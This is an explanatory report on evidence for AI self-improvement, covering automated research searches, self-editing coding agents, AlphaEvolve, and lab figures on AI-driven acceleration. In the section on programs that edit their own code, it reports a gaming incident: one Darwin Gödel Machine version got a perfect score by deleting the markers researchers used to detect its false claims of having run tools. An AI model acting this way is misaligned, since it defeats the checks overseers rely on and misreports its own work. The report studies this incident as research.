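In the growth models, the outcome depends on how much AI contributes to AI research. Researchers have begun to measure this by having AI systems try to improve other AI systems. The leading developers have also published figures about their own work, and those figures don't all agree.

### Many ideas, tested quickly

Zitong Yang, who gave the example of Einstein's equations, has also tested self-improvement directly. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, lists three ways in which people still limit AI systems. The systems learn inefficiently from small collections of text, they depend on a finite stock of human writing, and developers train them only with methods that human researchers have managed to find. To loosen the third limit, he set up an automatic search:

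1. A language model proposes changes to a program that trains another, much smaller model.
2. An automatic system writes the code for each proposal and runs the training.
3. The language model sees which changes helped, and proposes more.

One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The original training method produced an accuracy of 48%, and the best method from the search produced 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student who had worked on the same task. The other task was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was under 2.1 minutes.

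Yang thinks the AI made up for having worse ideas than a strong researcher by trying far more of them. That fits both results, since a student has time for only a few ideas, while the human record is the work of a whole community. But the AI beat the best student by only 0.6 percentage points, and on a test of 1,000 problems, luck alone would typically move a score like these by about 1.5 points.

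METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have made 82 improvements since May 2024 and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The AI models started from a version that was already close to the record, and each had up to $10,000 to spend. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. Two older models made no improvement distinguishable from random noise. METR very roughly estimates that a 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human work, so by that estimate people could have matched the best model for less than $4,000.

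Yang's search therefore nearly halved the training time from an easy starting point, while newer models gained almost nothing from a hard one. Even the easy gains may not be original, since a model may have read about the speedrun's tricks in its training data (METR, 2026). METR also warns that what works for a tiny model may not work for one a thousand times larger.

### Programs that edit their own code

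In Yang's experiments, the model that did the searching never changed. Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried something closer to self-improvement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, theirs tests changes to its code instead of proving that they help. It is a coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent looks at a task it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own program. If the new version still works, it joins an archive, and any version in the archive can become the parent of the next one.

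After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, which tests an agent's ability to fix real software bugs. The original version had solved 20%. On a second programming test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned, for example, to replace part of a file without rewriting all of it, and to produce several solutions and pick the best.

The agent could change its tools, its instructions and the way it organised its work, but not its underlying language model, the rule for choosing parents, or the tests. It could make better use of the model but couldn't make the model more intelligent, which limited how much it could improve.

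Still, the experiment has some bearing on Walsh's objection that being good at a task is different from being good at improving. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version made less progress. So the later agents seem to have been better at improving agents, as well as at fixing bugs. That may be special to programming, where the tests measure the same skill that self-modification needs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that even in programming, an agent's own score was a weak guide to how good its descendants would be, and they got better results by judging each agent by its descendants.

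Testing also went wrong in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers asked it to stop falsely reporting that it had run tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports.

In *Hyperagents*, a 2026 successor, Zhang and colleagues let the agent rewrite the previously fixed procedure it used to produce new versions of itself. The underlying language model stayed the same.

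Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) did affect its own language model, though indirectly. People give it a program and a way to score the results. Gemini models then suggest changes, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions and builds on them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. Finally, it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

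Gemini therefore helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models, but this feedback loop is slow and weak. DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle takes months. If each generation cut training time by 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve it. AlphaEvolve also couldn't decide what Gemini should learn or what would count as a better model.

Klainerman accepts that both systems can improve parts of the machinery they use to solve problems, but says they don't come close to showing a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He is plainly right about the 2025 results, which are small examples of the mechanism Good described, without the growth Good expected from it.

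### Research towards a goal that people set

More recent models do much better when somebody gives them a clear target. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a test that the company repeats with every new model. The model gets a program that trains a small AI system and has to make the program run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Favaro and Clark caution that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so nobody should expect to train a real model 52 times as fast. The comparison with people is more informative. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

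In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

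Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The AI agents' best methods reduced these failures more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. This is stronger evidence than one contest against two people. An important limit is that the failures were "well-characterized", meaning that researchers already knew what they were and how to measure them.

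Choosing what to work on is harder for the models, as the TASTE results suggested. In a related test, Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

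In all of those cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So the models could often correct a researcher's mistake, but a researcher who always followed their advice would also have given up many good decisions.

### DeepMind's two answers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

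A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI helping to build its successors, and AI could do a major part of that work without speeding up the whole. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might even have kept the pace from falling. But the October report deserves more weight, because it contained measurements and an executive has reasons to sound impressive in an interview.

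### OpenAI's falling losses

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports pretraining losses for OpenAI models, which companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce OpenAI's major mathematical results. These losses correspond to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the mathematical model, which is equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

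Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, although the usual scaling laws predict a slowdown.

Ordinary human research could explain this apparent start of an intelligence explosion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI was getting most of its progress from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once, which would produce a jump even if AI had contributed nothing.

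OpenAI's account is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The loss also leaves out the effects of later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with his own company's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores only 137. So models can improve rapidly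 while the loss stays flat, and a steep fall in the loss need not mean that overall progress has become seven times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in March 2026 and 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring a training run, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from figures like these that AI's performance on real research is well below what benchmarks and influential forecasts implied, and that the gap is growing. That's a good reason to distrust the forecasts, but the success rate on OpenAI's tasks still doubled in seven months.

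### Anthropic and its visitors

Favaro and Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code rather than their value. People also have to review the code, which has become a new bottleneck.

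Staff from METR, an outside organization, have since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, a rise in scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

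Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds details that make the figure less certain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

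The 80% is the most important number for self-improvement, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it would help competitors go faster. METR took no payment and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so its conclusion carries some weight, but it rests on judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and said it is hard to tell by exactly how much.

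Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by as much. A trial METR ran in 2025 supports this caution, since 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

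### Separating AI from computers and staff

A company's models might improve faster because it bought more computers, hired more researchers, found a good idea or used AI. The progress curves show only the combined effect of these causes. METR (2026) notes that estimating AI's share of the progress also requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed.

Training compute is the easiest factor to remove. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted equations to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of about 5 to 14 months. If this halving time now became much shorter, larger training runs couldn't be the reason. METR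 is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

But people can improve methods too, so the next step is to account for staff and the computers they use in experiments. Suppose that methods improve twice as fast as a year ago, and that past data suggest the company's new staff and computers would have raised the pace by half. These additions explain a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33, for everything else. AI could explain some of that remainder, but so could old research that is only now producing results, as gw suspects is happening at OpenAI.

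A new technique would also speed up progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on most of the measures it studied. It coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. People developed those methods, so it would have been wrong to credit AI with whatever part of that acceleration the computers and staff couldn't explain.

The cleanest method would be an experiment in which a company took the AI tools away from a randomly chosen half of a set of research projects and compared how far each half got with the same staff and computers. No developer has published such a trial on its own research, and it would be expensive. OpenAI has instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.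 These answers put AI, computers and people on one scale, but they rely on the same kind of self-assessment that misled the programmers in METR's trial.

### Three degrees of self-improvement

Some of the disagreement comes from using one name for several things. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a working group that was supposed to decide when it would be acceptable to start recursive self-improvement, and that soon found it needed to say what the phrase meant. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, describes cases that amount to three degrees:

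- **AI does some of the steps.** People still do others, but the work as a whole goes much faster.
- **AI does everything except supply the hardware or approve the steps.** People remain involved, though they may not understand what they are approving.
- **AI does everything.** Each system designs and builds the next without people.

Conitzer thinks the first already seems true. The evidence supports him on AI's share of the work, which is large at all three companies, but it is less clear on speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best evidence of an acceleration due to AI, while DeepMind found none and OpenAI gives AI the smaller part of the credit.

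No company has shown the second degree for a leading model. At OpenAI, agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and people at all three companies choose the research directions. But something like the second degree already happens on a very small scale. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. The system trained a small model from scratch from that single request, and when he asked for a better one, it tried various improvements, apparently with some success. He did none of the work. The result was far weaker than the system that made it, which he attributes to how little computing power it had.

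AI systems can now carry out the whole cycle of proposing, building and testing a model when the model is small and they are given the score to improve. Nobody has shown one doing this for a model better than itself. Of the systems described here, only those inside the companies are helping to build models better than themselves, and they work alongside hundreds of people.

The missing steps might not take long. Pachocki compares pretraining research with mathematics, where OpenAI had tested its models on open problems for more than a year before one model suddenly began to solve them. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, though he grants that pretraining depends more on experiments. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said that it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the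 assessment and wasn't confident.

The second and third degrees may also differ little in practice. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. He doubts that engineers would overrule a superhuman system's advice about its even more capable successor if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question.
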